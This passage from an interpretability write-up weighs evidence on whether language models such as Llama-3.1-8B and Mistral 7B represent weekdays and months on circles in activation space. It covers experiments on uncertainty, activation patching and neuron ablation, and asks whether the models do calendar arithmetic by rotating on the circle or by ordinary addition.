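The seven clusters may also partly reflect word identity. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) measured the share of a token's nearest neighbours in activation space that are the same word. This share was close to 1 in early and middle layers, and fell to around 0.2–0.4 in the last layers when the vocabulary was diverse. Since every excerpt ended in one of seven names, some clustering by name is unsurprising. An intermediate value would be more likely to appear with a phrase such as "the night between Monday and Tuesday", read at a later word.

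### Uncertain days and a shorter radius

A point between two days could also mean that the model is unsure which of them is correct. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording ranged from certainty about one day, through an even split, to certainty about the other. They read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

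As the wording became less certain, activations moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. When the wording was evenly split between two days, the average radius was 21–27% smaller than for the certain prompts, falling from 0.56 to 0.43 for days two apart. The typical angle to the nearest spoke barely changed. Once the wording favoured the other day, 76–95% of the activations lined up with that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty gave the same pattern, although neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly.

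Averaging the activations would have hidden this. Suppose half the even-split activations for Monday and Wednesday lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, all at radius 0.43. Their average points exactly at Tuesday, at radius 0.27, where there are no activations. A researcher who fitted a curve through such averages would wrongly conclude that the model has an intermediate state.

The result also suggests that a shorter radius is sometimes natural, and zeroing a latent can produce one. In the diluted example, where four parallel latents represent Monday, zeroing one leaves the angle unchanged and reduces the radius by 25%, about as much as an even split does. If the model then became less confident in its answer, it might be responding as it normally does to "perhaps Monday". Zeroing the only latent active on an exact Monday instead moves the activation to the centre of the ring, much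 further in than the average even split.

However, the uncertainty experiment measured the activation at the full stop, after the model had processed both days, whereas an ablation usually changes the activation at "Monday" itself. In the web text, the ring's radius at later tokens was roughly a tenth of its radius at the day's token, so radii at the two places aren't directly comparable. A better test would compare the activation at "Monday" after "perhaps on" with the activation after "certainly on".

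Two results from the day's own token suggest that a moderate change in radius there does little harm. The low-sensitivity regions at layer 2 run along the spokes, and in Engels and colleagues' layer 5 sweep, the angle affected the answer more than the radius did. Neither result shows that real inputs produce the shorter radius at that token.

### Concepts with seven values and concepts with many

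Gupta and colleagues don't regard the ring as an artefact. Their claim is only that the regions between the days don't represent meaningful intermediate values. They list three main limits:

- They studied a single concept with a discrete set of values, which may be especially likely to look discrete.
- Nobody knows exactly what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.
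- The scores of weekday words contribute substantially to the sensitivity pattern, though they don't fully explain it.

They add that the high sensitivity between days might be specific to the spline, since another curve through the same centroids would pass through different points between them. The clusters themselves are less disputed. Goodfire, the interpretability company that did the work on steering along the spline, also describes the model's outputs for these questions as seven clusters with a path fitted through them.

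For character counts, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve has a centroid for every count from 1 to 150, so a curve fitted through them only has to interpolate between consecutive counts. Each latent covers about 20 characters, so a point between the directions of two latents can represent an ordinary count such as 50. On the simplified weekday circle, a point between two latents lies between two days, where Gupta and colleagues found no meaningful state.

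When a concept has many values, a researcher can also test the interpolation directly, for example by fitting the curve through the even counts and checking whether it predicts the centroids of the odd ones. With only seven days, leaving out Wednesday opens a gap of more than 100°, so a poor prediction would mean little. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work, so their result shouldn't count against curves in general.

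Circuit tests can use on-curve interventions even when the ring is discrete. If a researcher moves from Monday to Thursday and tests only the final position, the result doesn't depend on the path between them. The problem arises when the researcher treats the model's response at an in-between point as evidence about an in-between value.

### Does the model calculate on the circle?

The model might calculate the answer without using the curve, even if the curve passed only through natural activations. Engels and colleagues describe the circles as the "fundamental unit of computation" in the calendar tasks. Their interventions show that two coordinates at the day's token can supply the starting day.

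Writing Thursday into the circle in place of Monday would give "Saturday" whether the model adds "two days" by rotating the circle or by converting the day to a number, adding 2 and converting the result back. So this test doesn't show how the model does the addition.

A related experiment has the same limit. In *Shape Happens*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) located subspaces that hold curved representations of dates and times. In the paper's opening example, adding noise to one such subspace cut accuracy from 81% to 45%, while adding noise to a random subspace changed it by about half a percentage point. The model evidently needs something in the first subspace, but the experiment doesn't identify which operation uses it.

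Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where Llama-3.1-8B combines the starting day and the step. At the last token of the question, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping an eight-dimensional subspace changed the starting day as intended in 98.7% of tests, and swapping another subspace changed the step as intended in 98.5%. Just after that MLP, swapping a subspace for the answer worked in 98.3%. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in this one MLP, several layers before a probe can reliably find a circle at that token.

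The failure to find a circle there is the weaker part of the argument, because the probe covered only the five leading principal components and could have missed a circle in lower-variance directions.

### Finding the sum inside a calendar question

A more direct test is to read the intermediate result. Feucht and colleagues ran "six months after August", copied the relevant subspace at layer 18 into an ordinary addition prompt, and let the model finish. The addition prompt should produce 14 if layer 18 holds the sum 8 + 6, but there is no obvious reason for 14 to appear if the layer holds a position on the month circle.

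The model gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a 12-month circle. For many questions that the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied state still contained the correct sum, 30. The model often seems to fail when converting the sum to a month.

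Copying in the other direction also worked. When the state from "6+8=" replaced the state in a month question, the model tended to answer "February". The predicted answer appeared at least 40% of the time for each of months, hours and weekdays. These interventions copy values from real prompts, but a learned subspace can still act through a dormant direction.

The model's errors on month questions fit this account. If the model used rotation, "four months after November" should be as easy as "four months after January". Addition gives 15 for the first and 5 for the second, and only 15 has to wrap around. With steps of up to 24 months, the model answered all questions correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when it was larger. Larger sums also tend to involve larger steps, which may be harder anyway. But even for steps of 12 months or fewer, the published totals imply only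 about 67% accuracy on questions that wrap around.

For weekdays, the same calculation shows almost no gap. With Monday as day 1 and steps of up to seven days, the model correctly answered 20 of the 21 questions that don't wrap past Sunday and 25 of the 28 that do.

Other weekday results are also less consistent. Copying the state from a weekday question into an addition prompt gave numbers that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. A separate steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, and suggest the cause may be the lack of one standard numbering. The case for ordinary addition is therefore strongest for months and hours, and weaker for weekdays.

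### Circles with other periods

Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than on circles with seven or twelve positions. On the circle with period 10, the number 14 lies four tenths of the way round, at the same point as 4 and 24. On the circle with period 5 it lies four fifths of the way round, and on the one with period 2 it lies with the even numbers. These positions, together with those on circles of longer period, identify the number.

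They trained probes for these circles on addition prompts alone, then used them to change the sum in calendar questions. Setting the angles for 6 should make any month question produce "June". On average this worked, but only after they multiplied each circle's radius by 10. Results also varied by prompt, with the intervention largely failing on "three months after January" and mostly succeeding on "seven months after January".

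A tenfold radius is far beyond anything in the clamping examples, so a hidden pathway could have produced some of the effect. Feucht and colleagues suggest that these features alone may not fully override later computation. The copying experiments are better evidence because they work without this amplification.

They also found that 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, write strongly to the subspace that holds the sum in addition prompts. The table shows accuracy for steps of up to one full cycle in the calendar tasks and for numbers up to 100 in addition.

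| Task | Unaltered | The 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in that MLP set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The column where only the 28 neurons remain active is the most persuasive. Damage from an unnatural activation can explain a fall in accuracy, but it can't easily explain why the model still answers 89.8% of weekday questions correctly after losing more than 99% of the neurons in that MLP. The neurons were also selected using only the addition task, so the weekday result doesn't come from choosing neurons for their effect on weekdays. But with the 28 set to zero, the model still answers 40.8% of weekday questions correctly,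 nearly three times the chance rate, so something other than these neurons must also contribute to the answer.

### How the two findings fit together

Engels and colleagues intervened at the day's token in the early layers, while Feucht and colleagues mostly studied the last token at layer 18. Both sets of results can be right if the model uses the circle only to supply the starting day for the addition. In that case, the interventions don't fully support calling the circle a "fundamental unit of computation".

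The models also differ, so Mistral 7B might do addition on the circle even if Llama-3.1-8B doesn't. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how Llama turns 14 into February, so a circle could have a role in that later step.

They also did not establish that the number comes from the circle at the month's token. The token's activation could hold the month's number in other directions too, and later layers could read those instead. The rotation test proposed in the previous section could settle this if the researcher rotated through all twelve months and read each sum by copying it into an addition prompt.

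If the model converts the circle to a number, the sum for "six months after" should rise by 1 with each month, then drop from 18 to 7 between December and January. If the number comes from other directions, the sum should not change. If the model adds on the circle, there should be no special break between December and January.
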